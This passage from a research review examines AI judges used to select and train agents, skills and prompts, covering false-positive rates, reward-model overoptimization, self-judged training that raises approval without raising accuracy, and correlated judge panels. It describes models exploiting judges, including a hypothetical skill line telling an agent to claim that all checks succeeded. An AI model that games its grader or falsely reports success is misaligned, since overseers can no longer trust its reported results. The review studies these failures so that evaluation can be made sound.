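where J is the share of good fixes accepted minus the share of bad fixes accepted. As an illustration, suppose the judge accepts 90% of good fixes from both versions, but 60% of the old version's bad fixes and 70% of the new one's. The true success rates are 55% and 60%. The judge accepts 76.5% of the old fixes and 82% of the new ones, a difference of 5.5 points, which is close to the true 5. Using the old error rates, the correction gives the new version (0.82 − 0.60) / 0.30, or 73%, and the apparent improvement grows to 18 points. Dividing by a small J has magnified the change in the judge's errors. In Li's data, this correction raised the average error in comparing two versions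 from 3.8 points to 19.5.

Judges can also disagree with the tests because an agent has a habit that the tests ignore. In a second dataset, two customer-service agents handled the same retail requests. A check of the final database showed that the Claude agent's success rate was 9 points higher than the GPT-4o agent's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points higher. The Claude agent often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the database check does not detect. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited this rule. The judge was right to count these violations if the company cares about the rule.

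Li does not establish why better agents' failures are more convincing. Adding the agents' closing messages to the judge's input did not raise its acceptance of failed fixes, which is evidence against the explanation that those messages persuade the judge. The tests might also wrongly fail more good fixes from strong agents. A separate model that saw the official solution disputed 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted, but it did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. People have not yet checked the fixes.

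None of these agents evolved under the three judges, so selection by the judges cannot have caused the rise in false positives. In an experiment that does select agents with a fixed judge, the false-positive rate may therefore rise simply because the agents have become more capable. To show that selection has favoured judge-exploiting traits, researchers would need to compare the selected agents with equally capable agents that the judge did not select.

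## Populations of texts, prompts and skills culled by a model

In the studies below, unlike Li's, a model selects which candidates survive, and the survivors shape later candidates. A judge's mistakes can harm such a population in two ways. In exploitation, a judge-exploiting trait spreads because it earns higher scores. In failed culling, bad candidates stay because the judge does not detect their failures.

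In failed culling, a population keeps members it should have lost. This can happen without any trait triggering the judge's mistakes or spreading through the population. Exploitation leaves survivors with a shared feature that an investigator can look for, but failed culling may not.

### Opinion pieces and stories

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, an early experiment, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) evolved opinion pieces about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. They wanted texts that were varied as well as good, so they kept an archive of 20 slots along a scale, such as romance to horror, with one text in each slot. Some runs used two scales and 100 slots. At each step, a language model was given a text from the archive and wrote a similar one. A judge placed the new text on the scale and was asked whether it was good or on topic. The text's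 quality score was how strongly the judge leaned towards "yes". If the new text scored higher than the one in its slot, it replaced it. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the team repeated every run five times.

As an independent check, six people, made up of the paper's authors and some colleagues, rated 140 of the resulting texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them read each text. Their ratings rose with the judge's score over most of its range, but the two were no longer correlated among texts that the judge scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts contained phrasings that the judge scored highly but people did not like.

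This pattern suggests exploitation, but a judge with purely random errors could produce much the same one. The scores are so close together that small errors are enough to change the ranking. To support a claim of exploitation, someone would need to identify a phrasing that the top texts shared, and nobody did.

The comparison between methods is more informative. In every row of this table, the raters saw texts that the judge had scored highest in their slot. The methods differ in what the writing model saw before it wrote.

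| What the writing model saw | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| The same hand-written examples every time | 4.13 |
| Texts from the archive of slots | 3.90 |
| Texts from the 100 highest-scoring so far | 3.53 |
| The hand-written examples in shuffled order | 3.50 |
| Any earlier text, whatever its score | 3.30 |

People preferred the first row, where nothing passed from one text to the next, to the third, where the judge's favourites became examples for later texts. The last row, which had inheritance but no selection, did worst. It is therefore more likely that texts drift away from good hand-written examples when the model keeps imitating its own output, and that selection by the judge slowed the drift, than that exploitation built up over generations, as the first comparison alone would suggest. Each average covers 15 texts, and the two raters of a text differed by 0.9 points on average,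 so the smaller gaps could be chance.

The judge's scores and the human ratings also ranked the writing models differently. Across three sizes of story-writing model, human ratings rose with size, from 3.43 to 3.60 to 4.03, but the archive's total score, which counts both quality and the number of slots filled, ended lowest for the largest model.

A side experiment in the same paper is a clearer case of exploitation. Bradley and colleagues replaced the judge's verdict with a similarity score. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the text scored well if its numbers were close to those of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to that phrase. In four matched comparisons, people rated texts evolved under the similarity score between 1.3 and 2.3, and texts evolved under the ordinary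 judge between 1.7 and 4.3. The score's bias is clear from how it works, the winning texts had the trait it rewards, and people found them worse. However, each comparison covered only ten texts, and a similarity score is much cruder than a model that reads a text and gives an opinion.

### Software, charts and instructions

MADE, the system with a population of four and three rounds of rewriting, has some of the most favourable results. Zhao and colleagues report that it met 61.9% of requirements on DevAI, a set of software projects, compared with 39.9% for the best competitor, GPT-Pilot. That difference does not measure the effect of selection, because it compares two different systems. The best of MADE's first four candidates already met 48.5%, and the three rounds added 13.4 points.

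Meanwhile, the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. DevAI has 55 projects, so this is a drop from two projects to one, which could easily be chance. Still, it means the gain came from partly finished projects.

Whether these gains are real depends on who did the final scoring.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Final scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI: requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not named |
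| InfoBench, hard set: every instruction followed | 72% | 95% | Not named |
| BigGen: reasoning, planning and similar skills (1–5) | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge |
| MatPlotBench: likeness to a reference chart (0–100) | 46.2 | 59.9 | The judge |

On BigGen, the judge's average score was close to the maximum, but the same judge had also done the selecting. The charts are a somewhat better test because the final scoring compares them with a reference image. Zhao and colleagues do not say how they determined whether a requirement was met in DevAI and InfoBench, so neither result can count as a hidden check.

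On the hard set of InfoBench, the evolved answers averaged 1,987 characters, against 2,025 for answers written in one go. Their higher scores therefore did not come from length, a familiar way to exploit a judge.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the judge's written comments contributed. When the rewriting model received scores alone, the chart result fell from 59.9 to 54.3, still well above 46.2. The comments account for less than half of the gain. The rest could come from selection over three rounds, or from having several attempts to choose from. The team found the judge's scores very repeatable, even after adding visual noise to the charts, which rules out random error but not systematic error.

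### Teams of agents

*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence of improvement, because the final scores came from the benchmarks' own tests and answers, which the judge did not see.

Each candidate in EvoMAS is a written description of a team of agents, which specifies each agent's instructions, tools and language model, and which other agents receive its output. For each new task, the system takes a few descriptions from a pool and runs them. A judge reads the results and the records of what the agents did, then rates qualities such as correctness and completeness. The score also includes a penalty for computing and time. Another model then edits one description or combines two, and the new team attempts the task. After a few such steps, the highest-scoring team handles the task and its description joins the pool for use in later tasks. The pool grew from 3 descriptions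 to 22 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 3 to 34 on BBEH-Mini, a set of reasoning problems.

Hu and colleagues reran the search with the true result in place of the judge's rating.

| Reward during the search | BBEH-Mini | WorkBench (office tasks) | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's rating | 44.4% | 48.9% | 63.8% |
| The true result | 47.8% | 50.4% | 66.9% |

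These gaps roughly limit how much harm exploitation of the judge could have done. The judge's errors, random and consistent together, lowered final accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points, and any loss from exploitation is part of that. When the team replaced the judge with Qwen3-235B, an openly available model whose verdicts were correct 90.4% of the time, final accuracy fell by only another 1.8 points.

Extra computing also doesn't fully explain the gains. In one comparison on SWE-Bench Verified, a single agent solved 33.6% of the bugs, and choosing the best of ten attempts raised this to 37.8%. EvoMAS solved 42.7% using fewer tokens than the ten attempts.

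Two features of the design may have protected it. The judge could see what happened when each team ran, which makes a merely plausible description less useful, and selection on any one task was brief. Accuracy did not keep rising with more steps. On BBEH-Mini it was 44.4% after one step, 49.1% after three and 47.6% after five. Exploitation would produce a fall after too many steps, but this one is no larger than the variation Hu and colleagues saw when they shuffled the order of the tasks. They do not report how the gap between the judge's scores and the true results changed as the pool filled up. The comparison with the true result uses the 44.4% from one step, so on BBEH-Mini the judge's biases may have had very little time to affect it.

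### Prompts for law exams

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used six rounds of selection by an AI judge to evolve the instructions that a language model receives before it answers questions from Swiss law exams. In each round, the model reviewed the answers that had scored worse than before, then critiqued and edited its instructions. Only the version with the highest average score from the judge on 240 questions went on to the next round. The researchers then tested the winning instructions with a different judge. The final test used 2,541 other questions.

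They ran this separately with two judges, the more lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3, using the same grading instructions for both. The table shows how much the score rose over the original human-written prompt.

| Model answering | Strict judge scores: prompt chosen by strict judge | Strict judge scores: prompt chosen by lenient judge | Lenient judge scores: prompt chosen by lenient judge | Lenient judge scores: prompt chosen by strict judge |
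|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

No prompt's gain vanished under the other judge, though a gain that came only from fitting one judge's peculiarities should have. For three of the four models, prompts chosen by the lenient judge even scored higher with the strict judge than the strict judge's own choices did. This is very hard to explain by a bias that only the lenient judge has.

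Elganayni and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of criticism each judge provoked. The strict judge's feedback led to prohibitions and case-specific instructions, such as which articles of the criminal code to leave out when a question concerns defamation. Some of these prompts also accumulated invented legal jargon. The lenient judge's feedback led to general plans for an answer. The case-specific instructions are a failure to generalize from the practice questions, which is a different fault from exploiting the judge. The evidence is also weak, because each combination of model and judge was run only once and another run might have found quite different prompts.

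A bias that both judges share would still affect the scores after the transfer. One of the lenient judge's prompts tells the model to divide every answer into an overview, key questions, legal basis, theory, analysis and conclusion. Since most of the judges in Soumik's tests favoured formatting, both judges might well reward this layout. Another prompt says "You may omit Swiss legal citations unless the question asks", and a law professor might well take marks off for leaving them out. The study shows that the prompts suit both judges, but it leaves open whether the answers are legally better because no legal experts graded them.

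### When bad skills stop leaving a library

Removing entries is an essential part of running a skill library, because agents keep adding to it. In *Ratchet* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues had a frozen model, Claude Opus 4.7, write skills from its own failures at programming tasks. A skill becomes eligible for removal after 100 trials. The system then computes

(successes − failures) / trials

and retires the skill if the result is −0.10 or lower, which means that it passed at most 45% of the time. The library holds at most 50 active skills, and when it is full the one with the lowest result makes way for a new one.

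The method works when grades are reliable. Over 100 rounds, the share of held-out tasks that the agent solved rose from 26% to an average of 58% in the last ten rounds, while an agent without skills showed no change. When the team retired skills too eagerly, after only 20 trials and for any result of zero or less, performance ended slightly below where it had started. Even with perfect grades, the rule is crude because it does not account for how well the agent does without the skill. On tasks where the agent alone succeeds 26% of the time, a skill that raises this to 40% is useful but would be retired under the rule.

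In *The Blind Curator* (2026), the same team tested what happens when the grader makes mistakes. They deliberately corrupted an always-correct reward, mainly in a report-writing task, with a check on programming. When the grader passed failures and failed successes equally often, bad skills were still removed. When its only mistake was passing failures, removal stopped once the false-positive rate exceeded a sharp threshold, and no amount of further data restarted it.

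Applying some algebra to Ratchet's rule shows where such a threshold comes from. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent really completes with a skill, and f the false-positive rate. If the judge accepts every real success, the share of passes it records is

q = p + (1 − p)f.

The rule retires the skill when 2q − 1 ≤ −0.10, so q must be 0.45 or less. Solving for p gives

p ≤ (0.45 − f) / (1 − f).

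When the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate e, the recorded share is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and the condition becomes p ≤ (0.45 − e) / (1 − 2e). The table shows the highest real success rate at which the rule still removes a skill. These numbers are calculated from the rule, not measured.

| Error rate | Judge only passes failures | Judge errs equally both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% |
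| 10% | 39% | 44% |
| 20% | 31% | 42% |
| 30% | 21% | 38% |
| 40% | 8% | 25% |
| Above 45% | None | None |

If the judge makes errors in both directions, every skill's record moves towards 50%, so a bad skill still looks worse than average. False passes alone move every record towards 100%. Once the false-pass rate exceeds 45%, even a skill that always fails has a good enough record to stay.

If false passes lift a weak skill's expected recorded success rate above the cutoff for removal, more trials make the rule less likely to remove it. Suppose a skill really succeeds 30% of the time and false passes raise its expected recorded rate to 50%. The chance that bad luck brings the record down to 45% or lower, where the rule removes the skill, is 18% after 100 trials and about 0.1% after 1,000.

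Real judges can easily have false-positive rates too high for Ratchet's rule to work well. Li found a median rate of 66% for GPT-5 mini, at which the rule would never remove anything, and 40% for GPT-6 Sol, at which it would remove only skills that almost always fail. EvoSpatial's judge, which decides whether records of an agent's work support a skill, seems much better. Yu and colleagues compared its decisions with people's and found that it accepted 9% of unsupported uses of a skill. If that is its false-positive rate, Ratchet's rule with this judge would still remove skills that succeed up to about 40% of the time.

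### Why the failure may not show

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the corrupted grades disabled skill removal in every domain, but the quality of the agent's work often held steady. It fell only where the false passes also kept the system from adding new skills. Ratchet's design suggests how this can happen, because it writes a new skill only after three failures of the same kind, and a judge that passes failed work can keep the count from reaching three.

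Competition for space may partly explain why quality held steady in some cases. If false passes occur at the same rate for every skill, they do not change the skills' ranking, so a full library can keep replacing its worst skill even when none falls below the retirement threshold. Zhang and colleagues had to count these replacements separately from real retirements to see that retirement had stopped. An agent that chooses among skills may also keep quality steady by not using the bad ones.

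Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, found that a curator can remove the wrong skills with little sign of the mistake. They studied rules that run an agent with and without a skill and retire the skill if performance barely changes. This happens when the model has already learned what the skill teaches, but also when the model fails either way, in which case the skill needs repair. In a library of 844 skills with suitable tests, a published rule of this kind retired 61% of the skills that the model had mastered and 57% of those where it failed either way.

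The team then actually deleted skills and ran the agent on 81 benchmark tasks. One version of the rule retired 31 skills, and for 28 of them no run had ever fully passed the skill's test, with or without the skill. The model still needed these 28, since they raised its partial scores. Yet the deletions lowered average reward by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, while deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1. An average over many tasks is a poor way to detect bad curation when most of the tasks never use the affected skill.

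Comparing runs with and without a skill has one advantage over Ratchet's rule. If the judge's false-positive rate, f, is the same in both, its leniency multiplies the difference in pass rates by 1 − f but doesn't change the sign. Suppose a skill lowers real success from 50% to 30%, and the judge passes every success and 60% of failures. The recorded pass rates are then 80% without the skill and 72% with it. Ratchet's rule would treat 72% as excellent, but in the comparison the skill still looks harmful, and more trials would make that clearer.

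The false passes in *The Blind Curator* were not exploitation, because they came from the experimenters and did not depend on what a skill said. Exploitation begins when some skills receive more false passes than others. For example, if a skill has a real success rate of 30% and the judge passes 10% of its failures, its recorded rate is 37% and it is culled. If adding a line that tells the agent to end every report by stating that all checks succeeded raises the false-positive rate to 30%, the recorded rate becomes 51% and the skill stays. The skill does no better work, but the line is a judge-exploiting trait, and a model that writes new skills in the style of the survivors will copy it.

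Differences in false-pass rates between skills also distort the ranking. If a skill succeeds 50% of the time and the judge passes 10% of its failures, its recorded success rate is 55%. A skill that succeeds 30% of the time and has 40% of its failures passed is recorded at 58%. A full library would then discard the better skill. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a judge before use by planting known defects and counting how many it passes. To catch exploitation as well, such a test would need to plant the same defects in work produced with different skills.

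### What a judge has to know

How many failures a judge passes depends partly on whether it could have done the task itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a reference-free judge as a solver. To grade an answer it works out its own answer, and it accepts the candidate's if the two agree. Suppose each question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the rest. It then accepts right answers at a rate of c and wrong ones at a rate of

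(1 − c) / (k − 1).

The judge's verdicts help separate right answers from wrong ones only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate. This requires c > 1/k, meaning the judge must be more accurate than random guessing. With four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that is right 25% of the time accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help identify the right answers.

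A judge must do better than guessing, but that may not be enough, because two models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts only answers that match its own. If it is right 40% of the time but shares half of the candidate's mistakes, it accepts 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Selection would then favour candidates that share the judge's mistakes, and a skill that teaches one of the judge's misconceptions would be a judge-exploiting trait even if it had no showy features.

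Chen and colleagues tested the model by having a judge score candidate skills while an automatic check made all the decisions, so that the judge's scores could not change which candidates it saw later. They also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, because otherwise a judge could appear to recognize right answers merely by giving high scores to easy questions, which candidates usually get right. The judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

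When the team did put judges in charge, the kind of mistake they made depended on how competent they were. Judges that failed the test let in skills that made the agent worse. A judge that passed let in no such skills and erred only by rejecting skills that would have helped. The model predicts this. With open answers, a judge that solves the problem itself hardly ever agrees with a wrong answer by accident, but it rejects every right answer that it could not find. A library run by such a judge would improve slowly and stay free of harmful skills.

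This account covers questions with a single correct answer, as Chen and colleagues stress. It fits software fixes much less well. A judge can find a fix convincing without working out its own, which may be why Li's judges passed so many faulty fixes.

Measured accuracy varies greatly with the material. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), an agent judged runs in which other agents had used skills. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good runs and on bad ones, was 0.568, where guessing gives 0.5. Better instructions raised this to 0.634. In the terms that Gupta and Joshi use for random error, a good run had an advantage of 0.14 over a bad one, or 0.27 with the better instructions, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), by contrast, a judge read only the text of finished skills. Its scores put 108 of 126 pairs (85.7%)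 in the same order as automatic tests did. Its instructions told it to ignore length and fluency and to mark down skills that contained literal answers. That judge had no part in selecting the skills, so selection had not favoured skills that exploited its weaknesses.

### Skills that change without selection

A trait can also become common because the rewriting model tends to produce it, regardless of how the judge scores it. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) provides a baseline in which a model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrote skills for 30 rounds without scores or comments. Rewriting was more likely to remove an item of content from the original skills if the model did not include that item when it wrote skills by itself, so the skills were most likely to lose the information they added for the model.

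Language models labelled the items as kept or lost, and the result does not seem to depend on which model did the labelling. Two other models agreed with the first on 82% to 90% of the labels. As a further check, the researchers swapped in the skill for a different task, so every item should have counted as lost. Two of the judges marked no more than 1.5% of the items as kept.

Skills that have grown more generic after 30 rounds under a judge may therefore have done so without the judge's influence. A study of selection needs a comparison group that the same model rewrites equally often but without selection. Bradley and colleagues had one, and it changed how their results look. The studies of MADE, EvoMAS and the legal prompts compare evolved candidates with the starting point or with other systems, and a comparison with the starting point cannot separate the effects of selection from those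 of rewriting.

### Which results show exploitation

| What evolved | Population and duration | Selected by | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and stories | 20 or 100 slots, 2,000 steps | Model's yes-or-no leaning | Human ratings | Judge tracks quality except at the top; exploitation suspected |
| Opinions | Archive of slots | Similarity to a phrase | Human ratings | Exploitation |
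| Software, charts, answers (MADE) | 4 candidates, 3 rounds | GPT-4o | None named | Higher scores, quality uncertain |
| Agent teams (EvoMAS) | Pool of 3 growing to 22 or 34, a few steps per task | Claude 4 Sonnet | Benchmarks' tests and answers | Improvement |
| Legal prompts | 1 prompt kept per round, 6 rounds | Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V3 | The other judge | Gains that transfer, no human check |
| Skills (Ratchet) | Up to 50 skills, 100 rounds | Reliable grades | Held-out tasks | Improvement |
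| Skills (*The Blind Curator*) | Skill library | Correct grades with added false passes | The uncorrupted grades | Failed culling |

The only clear case of exploitation involves a similarity score from 2023. The clearest improvement under a model's judgement occurred in EvoMAS, where the judge had information about what happened when the candidates ran. Failed culling has the firmest explanation. It follows arithmetically when a judge passes too many failures, and Li's measurements suggest that such judges are common.

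No candidates clearly exploited a modern judge in these studies, but that is weak evidence that such exploitation is rare. MADE ran for three rounds and the legal prompts for six, so a trait that first appeared by chance in the second round had little time to spread. The 2,000-step runs were long enough, but they used a 2023 judge, and people rated the texts only at the end. None of these studies followed a population through many generations under a capable judge and measured the population's quality at each step with a hidden check.

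## Selection and training with a hidden check

Several experiments have tracked both the judge's score and a separate measure of quality during selection or training. In most of them, the score kept rising after quality had stopped improving or begun to fall. In some runs and on some tasks, this did not happen.

### A true score that rises and then falls

The usual design for these experiments comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. Selection then used only a proxy's score, while the gold score measured how quality changed.

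They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N selection it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence can be derived by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of the model's ordinary answers on the proxy's score. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N has rank u with probability density N·uᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 answers must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) over selected answers, which equals log N + (N − 1) × (the average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

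The divergence is about 1.8 for the best of 16, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000, so selection strengthens slowly as candidates are added. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can overstate the divergence when a model has few possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3.

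Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 candidates, and the selected answer would become worse than an ordinary one only after about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

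Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is normally distributed too, each extra point of score brings

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality on average. With variances of 1 and 0.25, that is 0.8 of a point. Selection gains less than the score suggests, but it always gains something. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Arak and Enquist's hidden preferences arise in a similar way, from responses that training never tested.

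With larger proxies, the score on the hidden check improved more before it fell. Answering models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger model's score did not start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

A recent update uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of training data can support. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

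σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, stronger selection has no more reliable information to use. The best gains in their experiments fitted this pattern closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but √(log M) grows by only 40%. Collecting more comparisons is therefore a slow way to make a fixed judge safe for stronger selection.

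### A model trained on its own verdicts

A gold reward model can have its own biases. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a stricter check of whether the final number in an answer to a school maths problem matched the answer key.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both to write answers and to judge them. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without the key. Training used direct preference optimization, which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and makes the model more likely to write the accepted one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had found that the formula of Gao and colleagues also fits such training, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

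Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. This lowered its accuracy to 21% and left many wrong answers for training to work on.

Averaged over three runs on 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The judge–truth gap grew from 51 points to 74. About two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge was already far too lenient. Most of the growth came in the first round or two. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

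Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training could have made it a more lenient judge instead of a more persuasive writer. Zhou tested this by having the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had changed.

In a second comparison, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge's verdicts and kept everything else the same. The gap stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method alone.

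The accepted wrong answers were shorter after training than before, so the model had not simply learned to pad its answers. Zhou describes them as tidily structured, with incorrect arithmetic. Nobody isolated a single feature that made them convincing. The evidence that they exploited the judge comes from comparing them with the answer key, not from matching a trait in the answers to a known bias in the judge.

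Judges that were not used in training were also misled. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

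After training, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in that run and an average of 65% over three runs. On 255 questions, all three judges accepted the new wrong answer but had not all accepted the old answer. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the old one.

### How large the gap can get

The judge–truth gap has a ceiling that depends on accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

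gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. It can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but no more than 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, and it is when a developer uses the accuracy measured before training, because it then assumes that accuracy will not fall. It held in all four of these settings. With current accuracy, the bound cannot fail, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers.

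| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 4B model, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| School maths, 8B model, reasoning off | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| School maths, 4B model, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. On these questions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were truthful, so training did not inflate the judge's verdicts. In the third row, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap is small, mainly because the model made few mistakes. A developer who uses the same judge on harder problems could see a larger gap.

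The bound limits how far scores and accuracy can diverge, but with a strict judge the actual gap may be much smaller. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B. The gap between its scores and its accuracy still grew during training, but less than Qwen3-4B's. Zhou therefore multiplies the initial false-positive rate by 1 − a to rank systems roughly by risk.

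Inflation can also fail to appear when there is plenty of room for it. Zhou ran the same loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy was 24%. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy hardly moved. In the other two, the acceptance rate fell by 1 and 5 points. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether the model learns to exploit the judge's weakness depends partly on chance. In the three inflated runs, the answers also became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Length may have helped raise acceptance in these runs, although it did not with Qwen.

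Training on a model's own verdicts can work well. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, report real gains on integration problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On both tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic. Their best result was an 8% improvement for a 7-billion-parameter model.

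Zhou's largest gaps come from a much less favourable and rather artificial setting. The models are small, the questions are school maths, and accuracy is low because the experiment switched off reasoning, which people would normally leave on. With reasoning on, accuracy before training was 76% to 88%. The experiment is good evidence that training can raise judge approval without raising accuracy, but the 74-point gap is not an estimate of the gap in ordinary use.

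### Why more judges may not help

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three accept only one wrong answer in eight.

Zhou's argument against panels supposes that every judge responds to the same thing, which is how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. If each qᵢ rises with s, or at least never falls, then

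average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃).

The left side is how often a unanimous panel accepts a wrong answer, and the right side is how often it would do so if the judges' errors were independent. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of these and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers, but the panel accepts about 36% of them instead of 12.5%. If training replaces the implausible errors with plausible ones, the panel accepts 73%.

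Majority votes have the same weakness, as does any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Making answers more plausible raises every judge's chance of accepting them, and therefore the panel's.

Zhou's data fit this account. After training, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% accepted by its strictest member, Llama. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 47%. When Zhou used the panel's approval as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge outside the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

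The argument's weak point is its assumption that all judges are biased in the same direction. Lukassen and colleagues found that padding raises scores from one judge and lowers them from others. Judges with opposite biases could block each other's mistakes about padding, and the inequality would not apply to that feature. Whether real panels contain enough of this disagreement has to be measured.

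Measurements so far suggest that they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The check was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391 between judges' errors, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports about 3.5 votes for ten open models and finds that shared errors remain when the model family or prompt style changes. No one had selected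 the material in these studies to mislead judges, so the judges' errors were correlated even without exploitation.

### Selection without training

Zhou also tested best-of-N selection, using programming problems and leaving the model's reasoning on. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running them. Hidden unit tests showed which ones worked. The judge–truth gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 59 points when the judge picked the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

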